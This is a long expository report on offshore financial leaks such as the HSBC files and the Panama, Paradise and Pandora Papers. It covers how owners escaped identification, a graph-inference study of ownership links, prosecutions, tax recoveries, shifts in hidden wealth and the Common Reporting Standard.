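Alstadsæter and colleagues could check the leaks against other evidence because the Scandinavian authorities keep detailed records of household wealth. The HSBC files they used covered 30,412 clients with about 112,000 accounts, so journalists' figure of more than 100,000 clients may be closer to a count of accounts. They found 520 taxable Scandinavian households with HSBC accounts. They also matched 165 households in Norway and Sweden to Mossack Fonseca companies, and compared the leaks with 1,422 Norwegian and 6,811 Swedish taxpayers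 who had disclosed hidden assets under tax amnesties.

The evaders exposed by the HSBC leak looked much like those who came forward themselves, which suggests that the leak did not catch an unusual group. In both groups, about half of the hidden wealth belonged to the richest 0.01 per cent of households. But less wealthy evaders were slightly more likely to use an amnesty, and those who did had hidden about a third of their wealth, compared with about 40 per cent for the HSBC clients. The most aggressive evaders may therefore have been less willing to confess.

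Microeconomic Insights' *Tax evasion and inequality*, a summary by the same researchers, puts the overlap between the two groups at only 2 per cent. A biologist who marked 100 fish and later found only two of them in a second catch of 100 would estimate that the lake held about 5,000. This method can't easily be applied to tax evaders, because clients the authorities had already found in the HSBC files had little left to disclose. Even so, the small overlap makes it unlikely that either list came close to including everyone.

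Scandinavian data allow a rough estimate of how many very rich tax evaders neither appeared in the HSBC leak nor used a tax amnesty. About 1 per cent of the richest 0.01 per cent of Scandinavian households had undeclared money at HSBC, which managed about 2 per cent of the world's offshore wealth. If each evader used only one bank, about half of these households were hiding money offshore. In Norway and Sweden, 14.8 per cent of them had appeared in the HSBC files or used an amnesty by 2015, so about 70 per cent of the evaders had done neither. If each had used two banks of HSBC's size, the share would be closer to 40 per cent. The estimate rests on a handful of households at one bank, but it includes owners who can't be counted from leaks alone.

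The researchers treat the HSBC leak as a random event. That is reasonable for clients within the bank, since Falciani copied the records of careful and careless clients alike and HSBC recorded the people behind shell companies. It is less convincing for which bank leaked. In the researchers' model, a bank with more clients is more likely to suffer a leak, and they suggest that small banks may find it easier to keep a culture of secrecy. If so, HSBC's clients were more likely to be exposed by a leak than those of a small private bank.

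Matching also fails when an owner's other assets are hidden. Fifty of the 520 HSBC households seemed to have less than $100,000 in total, and half of those had more debts than assets. Since few people that poor keep money in a Swiss private bank, these households probably owned businesses or other offshore accounts that the records missed. A household that the leak had exposed at HSBC could therefore still have been hiding money elsewhere.

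The study measured how much people hid but not how long they had hidden it. The HSBC data describe the clients in 2007, and the wealth records used to rank them are from 2006. The amnesties don't show when the concealment began either, because a taxpayer who came forward had to pay tax going back ten years at most. A family that had kept money in Switzerland since the 1970s could pay what it owed without telling the tax office when it opened the account.

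## Owners who stayed unidentified after the leaks

An owner can stay unidentified even when a leak includes every file his provider has, because the provider may never have known who he was. The second leak from Mossack Fonseca shows that the firm didn't know who many of the people behind its companies were. ICIJ counts 1.2 million documents in that leak, and many of them concern the firm's attempts to find out whose companies it was running.

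### What Mossack Fonseca did not know

Two months after the firm discovered the theft of its files, it could not identify the owners of more than 70 per cent of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, or of 75 per cent of its 10,500 in Panama, according to ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm’s Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*. Pegg (2018), in *Panama Papers firm did not know who 75% of its clients were*, cites an internal audit that put the British Virgin Islands share at 72 per cent. On those figures, the firm could not identify the owners of about 28,400 of the 39,000 companies.

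The audit is only a rough guide to how many owners the leak missed. The archive may have contained some names that the firm's staff didn't know were there, since reporters often found owners in emails and powers of attorney. But some of the owners the firm thought it knew were probably nominees.

The firm's lawyer, Guillermina McDonald, said that the firm "always" knew what it was required to know about the owners, but regulators disagreed. In November 2016 the British Virgin Islands fined the firm $440,000, the largest fine in the territory's history. ICIJ's *BVI Hits Mossack Fonseca With Largest Fine Ever After Panama Papers Investigation* (2016) lists eight breaches, including failures to assess risk and identify customers. When the Seychelles regulator asked who owned some of the firm's 5,379 active companies there, employees admitted to one another that they might not be able to answer.

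The firm's search for owners' names created new records, because owners who wanted to keep their companies had to prove who they were. Jackie Chan sent a passport scan and an American Express statement, and aides to Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, sent an electricity bill. These documents leaked too, so an owner not named in the first set of files could end up in the second by cooperating, while one who ignored the firm's requests stayed out of both. In March 2017 a Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of the firm's companies wrote that a client had disappeared.

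### Why the names were missing

Often the intermediary had the owner's name and the provider did not ask for it. Transparency International notes that the authorities in the 21 jurisdictions where Mossack Fonseca worked did not record owners either, so in theory only the provider had to. But British Virgin Islands law at the time let providers rely on banks, law firms and other intermediaries to check who the owners were, according to International Adviser. If the Madrid surgeon's banker had ordered her company under that rule, her passport could have stayed in his office, and anyone who stole the provider's files in Panama would have found only the bank's name.

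Mossack Fonseca normally expected banks to verify the owners before it set up a company, but a bank might not want to do this. ICIJ (2016) describes a 2010 quarrel between the law firm and UBS, which had become much stricter after its troubles in the United States. One of the firm's partners complained that the bank wanted to "push their responsibility away". Under the deal that ended the quarrel, Mossack Fonseca took over administering UBS's shell companies and promised "special treatment" to the bank's customers, who kept their UBS accounts.

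Bearer shares can make an accurate file useless, because the holder can pass the certificate to someone else without telling the provider or the bank. Chang, Harrington and Rockmore (2025), in *Secrecy strategies*, point out that an owner who is not holding the certificate when asked can truthfully deny owning the company.

The same study used ICIJ's database to compare how often wealth managers with clients from 65 countries relied on bearer shares, bearer bonds and nominees. The countries with the highest use included Sweden, Germany, Iran and Belarus. The researchers suggest that owners hide their names from governments that might seize their money and from governments that are good at taxing it. Their measure describes a wealth manager's whole clientele, so it can't show what any one owner did. If the pattern is real, leaks will leave more owners unidentified from some countries than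 from others.

A nominee recorded as the owner can mislead an investigator more than a blank would, because the file looks complete. Sergei Roldugin may be one example, and another may be a banker who found his name in the Panama Papers and demanded that Mossack Fonseca delete it. He said somebody had supplied it without his consent and that he had never been involved with an offshore company. If he was telling the truth, the leak exposed the wrong man and the real owner is still unknown.

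Some declarations name the owners correctly but conceal their political connections. Law Gazette reports on a solicitor whose London firm had Mossack Fonseca set up a company for two women, to help manage properties in Knightsbridge worth nearly £60 million. He claimed they had no political connections. Press reports identified them as daughters of a central Asian head of state, and he admitted he had not checked properly. A false claim of this kind can spare a client the closer checks that banks and providers make on politicians' families.

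According to its internal emails, Mossack Fonseca suggested after the theft that a Uruguayan accountant write out and backdate a document about a company belonging to the family of Argentina's president, Mauricio Macri. The document would have made it falsely appear that the firm had known the owner's identity all along. The accountant refused, reportedly because a handwriting expert could easily have exposed it.

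### Inferring an owner from the other records

If a file omits the owner's name, the records around it might still identify him. Two companies that share an address, a director and a lawyer may well share an owner. In *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, a single-author preprint from the Technion in Israel, Bingham (2026) tested how far this kind of inference can go.

Bingham treated ICIJ's database as a graph, in which each company, person, intermediary or address is a point and each recorded relationship is a line between two points. The graph contains 814,344 entities and about 3.3 million relationships. Of these relationships, 84,172 link an entity to a person or firm labelled as its beneficial owner, or with a similar term. Bingham removed these lines and asked whether a computer could work out where they had been from the rest of the graph.

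The main test compared each true pairing of owner and company with a false one, matched for how many other links the record had. It scored each pairing by how many neighbours the owner and company shared, directly or one link further away, giving less weight to neighbours with a great many connections. The result was the share of comparisons in which the true pairing scored higher, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.500.

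That was exactly the result for owners with no other link in the database, and symmetry explains why. Suppose the Madrid surgeon and a dentist in Lyon each appear in the graph only as the owner of one company. Removing the two ownership lines leaves each of them as a point with nothing attached, and swapping the two points would not change the graph. Any method that uses only the pattern of links must then give the surgeon and the dentist the same score for every company, so it can match them to their companies no better than chance.

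A more powerful program can't identify the owner, because the graph no longer contains the information needed to do so. If n possible owners are interchangeable in the graph, the chance of picking the right one is at most 1/n, or one in 10,000 for a list of 10,000 people.

Owners with more links were easier to match, as the table shows.

| Owner's other links | Ownership links tested | Share of comparisons won |
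|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,303 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 32,614 | 0.559 |
| 2–3 | 29,542 | 0.665 |
| 4–7 | 3,417 | 0.748 |
| 8–15 | 881 | 0.781 |
| 16–40 | 239 | 0.764 |
| 41 or more | 176 | 0.955 |

The last row covers only 0.2 per cent of the ownership links. About 94 per cent belong to owners with three other links or fewer, and the average over the whole table is about 0.60. Even 0.955 is far from enough to identify an owner, because it measures how often the true match scored higher than a single false one. Among 1,000 false matches of the same kind, about 45 would on average score higher than the true match.

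Bingham also trained a neural network on the graph. It did better than the simple score for owners with some links, winning 67 to 87 per cent of comparisons, but got the same 0.500 for owners with none.

The Pandora Papers were an exception to the general rise. Nearly half of the ownership links come from that leak, and the computer did no better than chance there even for owners with 16 to 40 other links. Those links mostly led to addresses and intermediaries that served other companies. In the Paradise Papers, the remaining links connected up to 99 per cent of the best-connected owners to their own company in three steps, but in the Pandora Papers the figure was never above 14 per cent. Bingham attributes this gap to differences in how providers recorded ownership. The gap could also come from how ICIJ built the Pandora part of the database, since ICIJ searched those files specifically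 for beneficial owners.

Matching names did little to identify these owners. Of the owners with no other link in one leak, 94.6 per cent had a name that occurred nowhere else in the database. Name matching produced results in about 7 per cent of cases, but many of these matched different people who shared a common name. Bingham considered the match trustworthy for at most 0.7 per cent of all the ownership links. Only 0.04 per cent of the owners' names matched an American sanctions list of 20,000 names. ICIJ did not merge most similar names, so some matches may have been missed because of different spellings.

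The neural network did not use countries either. A Spanish owner is more likely than a Japanese one to own a company that a Spanish bank ordered, so adding nationality would probably help the network do better than chance. It would narrow the list of candidates, but rarely to one.

The choice of test can make such a program look better than it is. When Bingham compared true owners with people already connected to the company, the share of comparisons in which the program chose correctly rose from 0.577 to 0.989, but only because it had learned to pick whichever candidate had no connection. That rule would be useless in a real search, where nearly everyone in the database has no connection to the company.

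The preprint misreports one of its results. According to the heading of its opening figure, four in five owners are isolated, meaning they have no other link, and according to its conclusion, such owners dominate the data. The correct share is 20.6 per cent, or about one in five. The larger figure seems to come from a different measure. In 76.2 per cent of the pairs, no chain of remaining links joined the owner to the company, but many of those owners had links to something else. The mistake doesn't affect the symmetry argument, which anyone can check without the data.

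None of these figures measures how many owners are still unidentified. Bingham could test the method only on links that ICIJ already had, so the true owner was always in the graph. An owner whose name never reached the provider isn't in the graph, so no method could find him there.

The database seldom labels an entity's beneficial owner. Only 15,245 of the links with that label come from the Panama Papers, so at most 7 per cent of Mossack Fonseca's 214,488 entities have a labelled beneficial owner. Other entities may have their real owner listed as a shareholder, and documents that ICIJ did not publish contain more names.

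### The intermediaries behind the missing names

Bingham concludes that investigators should focus on the firms and addresses used for concealment, because these have many links. The busiest 1 per cent of intermediaries in the database, about 256 firms, account for 62.7 per cent of the links between intermediaries and the companies they ordered.

In an earlier study of the same database, *Complex systems of secrecy*, Chang, Harrington and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion. They mapped 79,458 clients from Russia, China, Hong Kong and the United States and the 5,711 intermediaries who served them, then removed the busiest intermediaries one at a time. The Russian and Chinese networks fell apart after losing one or two, while the American and Hong Kong networks changed little.

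Chang and colleagues looked at 26 Russian oligarchs under sanctions. In their graph, 124 points, including companies, nominees and addresses, were enough to connect them all. Markom Management, a small London firm with 369 clients, served six of the 26, while the Bermuda arm of Appleby, which had 72,316 clients, served two. The researchers think that wealthy Russians prefer a few trusted advisers with short client lists, partly because fewer people can then leak their information.

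The study probably understates the number of advisers per client. It gives an average of 1.036 intermediaries per client, but its own count of 143,795 links would give 1.8. Both figures omit advisers who used providers whose files have never leaked. The study also describes its clients as extremely rich individuals, but they outnumber the roughly 71,000 people labelled as beneficial owners in Bingham's data for all countries. Many must therefore be listed in the files as directors or shareholders, and some of those may be nominees.

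Both studies use ICIJ's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But their finding fits Mossack Fonseca's own files. The firm had to know who ordered and paid for each company, even when it didn't know who owned it. An investigator with a file that named no owner would usually know which bank or lawyer to ask, and the same bank or lawyer might have the names behind hundreds of other companies.

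Chang and colleagues recommend sanctions on the intermediaries. These could cut owners off from the people who manage their money, but would not by themselves reveal the owners' names. To learn the names, an authority has to get the intermediary's records, as the United States did with some of those held by UBS. Bingham prefers public registers of beneficial owners, but an owner who put a nominee's name on a bank form could put the same name on a register.

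The intermediary may not know the owner either. The solicitor in the Knightsbridge case had never met his clients. The Swiss law firm Dietrich Baumgartner, which has 162 clients in the oligarch study, helped with the paperwork for the companies in Roldugin's name. Bank Rossiya's employees had ordered those companies, so the law firm's files might lead an investigator only as far as the bank.

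## What happened to the owners who were named

Owners who were named could lose office, money, freedom or the property itself. Tax bills are the most common consequence on public record, and prison sentences were rare. Most owners whose later history is known kept what they had left after paying.

### Politicians who fell and politicians who stayed

Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, the prime minister of Iceland, was the first leader to lose office. The Panama Papers revealed that he and his wife owned a company in the British Virgin Islands. Protesters gathered outside parliament the day after the first stories appeared, and he resigned within days.

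ICIJ's *Ten years after the Panama Papers* reports that in 2017, more than a year after the leak, Pakistan's Supreme Court removed the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, because of what the documents had revealed about his family's properties abroad. A year later a court sentenced him to ten years in prison and fined him $10.6 million. But he returned from London in 2023, had his convictions overturned and won a seat in parliament in 2024.

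Other leaders stayed in office. David Cameron, the British prime minister, admitted benefiting from an offshore trust his father had created, and the Miami Herald reports that he resisted calls to resign. He left that summer because he lost the referendum on European Union membership. Mauricio Macri remained president of Argentina until voters replaced him in 2019. By 2021 his brothers were on trial for money laundering in connection with $4 million in a Swiss account held in the name of an offshore company that appeared in the leak.

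In Malta, the Panama Papers revealed that Prime Minister Joseph Muscat's energy minister, Konrad Mizzi, and chief of staff, Keith Schembri, had secret companies in Panama and trusts in New Zealand. Schembri kept his post until November 2019, when he resigned after police questioned him about the murder of the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia. They released him without charge. In March 2021 prosecutors charged him with money laundering, corruption, fraud and forgery in relation to his offshore holdings. The Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation was still calling for convictions in 2026 (*10 years after the Panama Papers, we need convictions*).

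Whether a politician lost office depended on who could remove him as well as on what he had hidden. Icelandic protesters and Pakistani judges had that power, but Schembri's boss kept him in his job for three and a half years. Losing office did not affect a politician's offshore assets, since a resignation gives nobody a claim on a company in the British Virgin Islands.

### The money governments recovered

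ICIJ asks governments how much they have collected in taxes and fines because of the Panama Papers. ICIJ's *Panama Papers revenue recovery reaches $1.36 billion as investigations continue* gave that total for 24 countries in 2021. The total was about $1.3 billion in 2025, because some authorities had corrected their figures downwards while others had collected more, and ICIJ still put it at "at least $1.3 billion" in April 2026. IFC Review's *Panama Papers leak has led to nearly $2B in recouped taxes* draws on Canadian reporting of the same tally, and its figures seem to be in Canadian dollars. For example, it lists $297 million for France, while ICIJ lists about $208 million.

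The table combines ICIJ's counts from 2021 and 2025, in millions of US dollars. The Panama Papers column can't be added up to check the total, because its figures come from different dates and some of the 2021 figures may have changed since.

| Country | Panama Papers | Date of figure | Other leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 252.8 | 2021 | |
| Sweden | over 237 | mid-2024 | |
| France | over 208 | end of 2022 | 16.3 from the Paradise Papers, nearly 260 from the HSBC files |
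| Germany | 195.7 | 2021 | |
| Spain | 175.3 | 2025 | over 50 from the Paradise and Pandora Papers |
| Australia | nearly 138 | 2021 | |
| Belgium | nearly 42.2 | 2025 | over 6.2 from the Pandora Papers, over 171 from the HSBC files |
| Norway | nearly 34 | 2021 | |
| Netherlands | about 30.6 | 2025 | |
| Mexico | 25.1 | 2025 | 30.3 from the Bahamas Leaks |
| India | over 17.4 | 2025 | |
| New Zealand | over 8 | 2025 | |

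The $1.3 billion that governments reported collecting comes to about $6,000 for each of the 214,488 entities in the Mossack Fonseca files. That average understates what tax-evading owners paid, because many other owners owed nothing and many countries never reported what they collected. The United States gave ICIJ no information. Israel said it had issued dozens of assessments but had not recorded which leak each one came from.

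Some of this money came from banks and other financial institutions rather than from owners. German authorities had collected €140 million by April 2018, and ICIJ quotes the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* as saying that North Rhine-Westphalia alone had received €100 million in fines from such institutions. If the €140 million includes those fines, intermediaries had paid about 70 per cent of Germany's recoveries by then.

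Governments also collected much less than they found. By 2025, Indian officials had examined more than $1.6 billion in undisclosed assets connected with the Panama Papers and collected $17.4 million in tax, about 1 per cent of that amount. Nine years after the leak, Canada had finished 310 audits and had more than 130 still open. Its tax agency complained that many taxpayers delayed or refused to hand over documents. Those who lose an audit can still go to court, so an owner who fights can keep his money for a decade after the leak exposes it.

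### Who came forward in Colombia

Totals like these can't show how being named affected owners, because some of those who paid might have come forward anyway. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha (2021), in *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World*, used Colombian tax records to isolate the effect of being named. Colombia taxes personal wealth, and it let people declare hidden assets if they paid a penalty of 10 per cent in 2015, 11.5 per cent in 2016 or 13 per cent in 2017. The Panama Papers came out between the first and second rounds.

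ICIJ's data linked 1,751 people to Colombia, and the researchers matched 1,208 of them by name to tax records. Some of the rest were probably children, foreign middlemen or nominees. ICIJ's *How the Panama Papers spooked Colombia's elite* reports that the tax agency, where Ávila-Mahecha worked, began contacting almost 2,000 people named in the leak.

For the main comparison, the researchers took 59,483 people who had filed a wealth tax return in both 2015 and 2016. The leak named 504 of them. If D is the share of a group that disclosed hidden wealth in a given year, the effect of being named is:

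(D named, 2016 − D named, 2015) − (D unnamed, 2016 − D unnamed, 2015)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the higher penalty in the second year. *Wealth Taxation in Developing Countries* (Londoño-Vélez, 2021) estimates that being named raised the chance of disclosing by 27.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points, or about 138 extra people out of the 504. The named group's wealth tax rose by about 30 per cent relative to everyone else's, and by 134 per cent including penalties.

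Most of the effect came from rich people because they were the ones named in the files. ICTD's *Can wealth taxation work in developing countries* reports that the wealthiest 0.01 per cent of Colombians were 24 times as likely to be named as the wealthiest 5 per cent. It also reports that people's declared assets fell significantly right after they set up an offshore entity, which suggests that many did not set it up for purely commercial reasons.

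The timing of the leak weakens this comparison, because Colombia announced an agreement to exchange tax information with Panama in the same month. Anyone with a Panamanian company had reason to fear the agreement, and people in Mossack Fonseca's files were far more likely to have one than the average taxpayer. Some of the 27 points may therefore be due to the agreement. The comparison may also understate the leak's effect, because people with companies at other firms, who count as unnamed, may have come forward for fear of a leak there.

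Over the whole scheme, 453 of the 1,208 named taxpayers (37.5 per cent) disclosed something. The rest include people who had already declared everything, people who had lent their names to somebody else, and evaders who decided to wait. The tax records don't show who belongs to which group. Those 453 were about 4 per cent of the roughly 12,000 taxpayers who used the scheme, so most of the hidden wealth Colombia learned about came from people whose names did not appear in Mossack Fonseca's published records.

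### Keeping the property

Participants in Colombia's scheme declared hidden wealth worth 1.73 per cent of the country's GDP and paid penalties worth 0.21 per cent of GDP, or about 12 per cent of what they declared. They kept the rest but owed tax on it each year from then on. Igor Olenicoff, the UBS client, gave up about a quarter of what he had offshore.

A tax debt can consume a fortune if the concealment lasted long enough, as it did for Sam Wyly, who owed far more in interest and penalties than in tax. But a court assessed his debt after a fraud trial, and owners who settle early usually avoid most of the penalties.

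Governments can sometimes confiscate the asset itself, usually by proving that it came from a crime. This is much harder than proving that the owner failed to declare it, because the prosecutor has to connect the money to a particular bribe or theft, perhaps committed decades earlier in another country. A leaked power of attorney identifies who controls a company but may contain nothing about where its money came from. ICIJ's totals cover tax and fines, and no similar count exists for confiscated property.

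### Prosecutions of owners and intermediaries

Richard Gaffey, an accountant, was the first American charged over the Panama Papers. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit tax evasion, among other crimes, and in September 2020 a court sentenced him to more than three years in prison. His client Harald Joachim von der Goltz, who had owned offshore companies while living in the United States, also went to prison. Von der Goltz's son pleaded guilty too and repaid more than $230,000.

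This was one of the few cases where a court punished both the owner and the person who helped him. The table lists it with other outcomes, timed from publication in April 2016.

| Defendant | Role | Outcome | Years after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harald Joachim von der Goltz | owner | prison, United States | 4 |
| Richard Gaffey | accountant | over three years in prison, United States | 4 |
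| Jürgen Mossack and 27 others | accused of setting up shell companies | acquitted, Panama | 8 |
| Nordea | bank | $35 million, New York | 8 |
| Four Gazprombank bankers | bankers | convictions upheld, Switzerland | 10 |
| Christoph Zollinger | partner in Mossack Fonseca | suspended sentence, Germany | 10 |
| Swedbank | bank | $50 million, New York | 10 |

The Panamanian case concerned shell companies used in scandals in Brazil and Germany. The court acquitted Mossack and the others in 2024 for lack of evidence. Mossack's partner, Ramón Fonseca, died before the verdict. Obermaier reports in *Teilgeständnis in Panama-Papers-Prozess* that Mossack still lives in Panama and is still wanted under an international arrest warrant.

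German prosecutors had more success with Zollinger, a Swiss-Panamanian lawyer who became a partner in the firm in 2004 and left years before the leak. They obtained a warrant for him in 2020 and charged him in 2023, but his trial in Cologne began only in March 2026. He said he had mostly dealt with IT and internal procedures, but a leaked 2011 email showed him overruling colleagues who had doubts about keeping Rami Makhlouf, the Syrian president's cousin, as a client.

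Zollinger admitted helping clients evade more than €13 million through 50 companies, and prosecutors dropped the charge that he had formed a criminal organisation. taz's *10 Jahre nach Panama Papers* reports that in April the court gave him a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and ordered him to pay €100,000. Prosecutors had asked for a suspended sentence of two years. The judge said Zollinger had confessed and had not helped the evaders directly. According to ZDF's *Kölner Gericht verhängt Bewährungsstrafe* (2026), the judge also said the people responsible for the €13 million loss had since paid all of it.

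Swedbank's July 2026 settlement with New York partly concerned its conduct after the leak. Customers of its Estonian subsidiary had used Mossack Fonseca, and New York's financial regulator asked Swedbank about its relations with the firm once the stories appeared. Cota (2026), in *Swedbank fined $50 million by New York authorities over Panama Papers revelations*, reports that the regulator accused the bank of withholding information and misleading investigators. The penalty applied to the bank and left the customers' own liability to other authorities.

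In this table, courts and regulators punished one owner and eight intermediaries, counting the four bankers separately. That ratio exaggerates how often owners escaped, because banks' settlements are public but owners usually settle with their tax office in private, as the German owners behind Zollinger's 50 companies seem to have done. Cases outside the table have also involved owners. Colombian prosecutors charged 19 people in October 2017, Germany had opened 71 criminal cases by 2018, and France's financial prosecutor was still pursuing 15 investigations in January 2021. ICIJ (2026) reports that British prosecutors have accused Nigeria's former oil minister Diezani Alison-Madueke, who appeared in the Panama Papers, of living in luxury on corrupt oil deals.

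Prosecutors have reasons to prefer charging intermediaries to charging owners. One lawyer's conduct can support charges over dozens of companies, and the relevant papers are in his firm's files. To convict an owner, a court must decide who owned the money, and if he lives abroad, a government must be willing to extradite him. In the Swiss bankers' case, the court did not have to decide who owned the money in Sergei Roldugin's name.

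A case against someone named in a leak may also have little to do with the leak. In June 2026 Cyprus's anti-corruption authority referred the country's former president, Nicos Anastasiades, to the attorney general for possible abuse of power. Starkman (2026), in *Cyprus anti-corruption watchdog refers former president to prosecutors*, links the referral to the Pandora Papers, and one allegation is that Anastasiades obstructed a money-laundering inquiry into his former law firm. But the referral followed the authority's two-year examination of a 2022 book by one of his former aides. Anastasiades denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have yet to decide whether to charge him.

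### What investors did

Shareholders of listed companies reacted much faster than courts or tax offices. In *The Value of Offshore Secrets*, O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume (2019) identified 338 listed firms in the Panama Papers that had used secret offshore companies. They measured each firm's abnormal return, the change in its share price beyond what overall market movements would predict. By this measure, the leak erased $174 billion of the firms' value, or about $515 million per firm on average.

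In an earlier version of the study, O'Donovan and colleagues estimated that the firms lost 0.7 per cent of their value, or about $135 billion. The total is large because the firms were large, with an implied combined value of about $19 trillion. The finding that they lost value is more reliable than the estimate of how much, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point would change the total by $19 billion.

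The loss was more than a hundred times what governments recovered, but the two sums measure different things. A share price reflects what investors expect a firm to earn for years ahead. Investors may have expected fines, but they may also have expected the firm to lose profits that depended on secrecy. The firms later avoided less tax and sold less in countries with a reputation for corruption, which fits the second explanation. The loss also fell on every shareholder, including those who did not know about the offshore companies and those whom managers had used the companies to cheat.

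The researchers estimate conservatively that one in seven firms has offshore secrets, but the earlier version of the paper linked only 1.7 per cent of its sample to the leak. If both figures are about right, the Panama Papers exposed roughly one in eight of the firms with such secrets.

### Why the Paradise and Pandora Papers brought in less

By 2025, seven countries had recovered at least $76.4 million after the Paradise and Pandora Papers, about a seventeenth of the total for the Panama Papers. Part of that gap arises because fewer countries reported figures for the later leaks, and Italy and Ireland combined several leaks in one sum. The gap remains when leaks are compared within one country, which reduces this problem. France collected about 13 times as much from the Panama Papers as from the Paradise Papers, and Belgium collected about seven times as much from the Panama Papers as from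 the Pandora Papers.

Time explains some of the difference for the Pandora Papers, which were less than four years old when ICIJ counted. It explains less for the Paradise Papers, which had been out for more than seven years, because the Panama Papers had brought in more than $700 million two years after publication.

The leaks also differed in how much tax evasion they revealed. Many of the Paradise Papers came from government registries or from Appleby, whose business included legal tax planning for companies. The Pandora Papers named far fewer owners than there were companies in the Panama Papers, and some of those owners had declared everything. Tax offices can't collect penalties from owners who broke no law, even if the news coverage embarrassed them.

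A few taxpayers can account for large recoveries. Spain recovered more than $50 million from the two later leaks after investigating just 38 taxpayers. Chile's tax authority expects about $1.5 billion from cases tied to ICIJ's investigations, and Chilean reporters believe that most of it is a single claim against the mining company Glencore, which is contesting it in court. If Glencore loses, its bill could exceed everything that governments have recovered from the Panama Papers.

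France and Belgium recovered more money from the HSBC files than from any of these leaks. Officials started work on them earlier, but the main reason is probably that the files recorded accounts and their balances. Inspectors could use these to calculate a tax bill, and clients had less to dispute. By contrast, a provider's file may show that someone owns a company without showing whether the company has any money.

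## Where hidden wealth went after the leaks

Tax offices collected money from the owners whose names they had, but most people with hidden money used banks and firms that had not leaked. These people could declare the money, move it or leave it where it was. Many seem to have avoided tax havens after the first leak. Later rules made bank accounts much harder to hide, and some owners then changed providers, countries or the kinds of assets they held.

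### The flight of deposits after the LGT leak

Johannesen and Stolper measured the response to the LGT leak using Bank for International Settlements data on the deposits foreigners hold in each banking centre. They classed 18 centres as havens, roughly those refusing to cooperate on tax in early 2009, and compared them with other centres. They set each centre's deposits at the end of 2007 to 100 and tracked them quarterly. As in the Colombian study, the effect is the difference between the two groups' changes.

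Deposits in havens and deposits elsewhere grew at the same pace until the end of 2007. In the first quarter of 2008, when German investigators raided Klaus Zumwinkel's villa, deposits elsewhere kept growing strongly while those in havens hardly grew, leaving a gap of more than ten points. The researchers call this a flight of deposits. Some owners must have withdrawn money while others paid it in, but on average deposits in havens stalled rather than fell.

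The financial crisis had also begun by then. If it had hit banks in havens especially hard, deposits between banks should have fallen there too, but they did not. Double counting is harder to rule out. An owner who moved money from Zurich to London lowered the havens' figure and raised the comparison figure, so the gap overstates how much left the havens. The data also omit shares and bonds, and deposits made up only about a quarter of the financial wealth in havens.

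Johannesen and Stolper then used daily share prices to calculate Swiss banks' abnormal returns after the raid, relative to the European market.

| Swiss banks | Abnormal return over four trading days |
|---|---|
| Eight that American authorities later investigated | −6.1% |
| 30 that later admitted helping Americans evade tax | −1.2% |
| All 38 | −2.2% |
| Banks with no known link to tax evasion | +0.1% |

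When the researchers gave larger banks more weight, the loss was about 3 per cent, or $27 billion. The LGT files had not leaked from any of these banks, so investors apparently expected the banks to lose business. Investors may also have feared prosecutions, but by 2017 Swiss banks had agreed to pay less than $6 billion in American penalties.

Twelve later leaks, or new uses of leaked data, had much weaker effects. Haven deposits fell by about 2.5 points relative to the others, and the banks' shares were down 0.7 per cent after three days and 0.4 per cent after five. Johannesen and Stolper think that owners learned from the first leak that leaks could happen, and so learned little from later ones. Publicity doesn't explain the difference, because people searched the internet for related terms about as often after the later leaks as after the first. Alternatively, the most nervous owners may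 already have left.

Averages across all havens don't show money that moves from one haven to another. *Spillover Effects of Offshore Leaks* (2023), a preliminary draft, found that inflows of deposits and investments fell more in havens that featured more prominently in each leak. Owners may have been avoiding the havens in the news while still keeping their wealth secret.

### From Mossack Fonseca to Trident Trust

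Other owners stayed in the same haven but switched providers. More than 700 companies applied to move from Mossack Fonseca to Trident Trust after April 2016, in what Trident staff called the "MossFon Project" (Miami Herald, *Panama Papers put one company out of business*). Even if all of them were among Mossack Fonseca's 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, they made up only about 2.5 per cent of that group. Hundreds of other companies went to different providers.

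A company's old agent normally helps with the handover to a new one, but Mossack Fonseca was facing raids and investigations. Trident used a rule in British Virgin Islands law that let a local lawyer file the change without the old agent. It also asked clients for new documents, including police certificates or bank letters when its compliance staff had doubts. Members of the Saudi royal family sent diplomatic passports and a résumé.

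Chalerm Yoovidhya, an heir to the Red Bull fortune, applied in November 2016 to move three companies to Trident. One of them held about $110 million in jewellery, art, property, boats and cars. The files don't show whether the transfer went through, but the application alone gave Trident a record of his assets, and that record came out in the Pandora Papers less than five years later. Owning such companies is legal, and Red Bull called the matter private.

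The number of offshore companies that people form or keep is an unreliable measure of the leaks' effect. Formal dissolutions in Panama rose sharply after 2013, but an owner who dissolves a Panamanian company may already have another one elsewhere. Markets also affect the numbers. The American share prices and British property prices that Haberly and Gullo tracked accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the number of companies formed each year. Two series that both rise for years will match closely whatever the cause, so the year-to-year changes are a better guide. Prices accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in those changes, more than all the national political and economic conditions in the study combined. The data end in 2015, so they can't show the effect of the Panama Papers, but they do show that a fall in new companies can have causes other than a leak.

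In the same study, stronger courts and property rights led people in highly corrupt countries to form more offshore companies, so better government may not always keep wealth at home.

### How the Common Reporting Standard works

A leak exposes the clients of one firm or a few. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which governments led by the OECD and the G20 agreed in 2014, is meant to have foreign account holders everywhere reported every year. Previously, a tax office generally had to suspect someone before it could ask another country about them. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) reviews the system's first decade for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris.

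Suppose the Madrid surgeon's company has its account in Luxembourg. The bank has to determine where the company is resident for tax and whether it is active or passive. A company is active if less than half of its income comes from sources such as interest, dividends and rent, and less than half of its assets produce such income. The surgeon's company only holds investments, so it is passive, and the bank must identify her as the company's owner.

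Once a year, a Luxembourg bank reports a Spanish taxpayer's name, account balance and income from the account to the Luxembourg tax authority, which sends them to Spain. Spanish officials match the report to her tax file and check whether she declared the money. Countries began applying this reporting system in 2016. By 2022 it covered about €12.6 trillion and 118 tax administrations.

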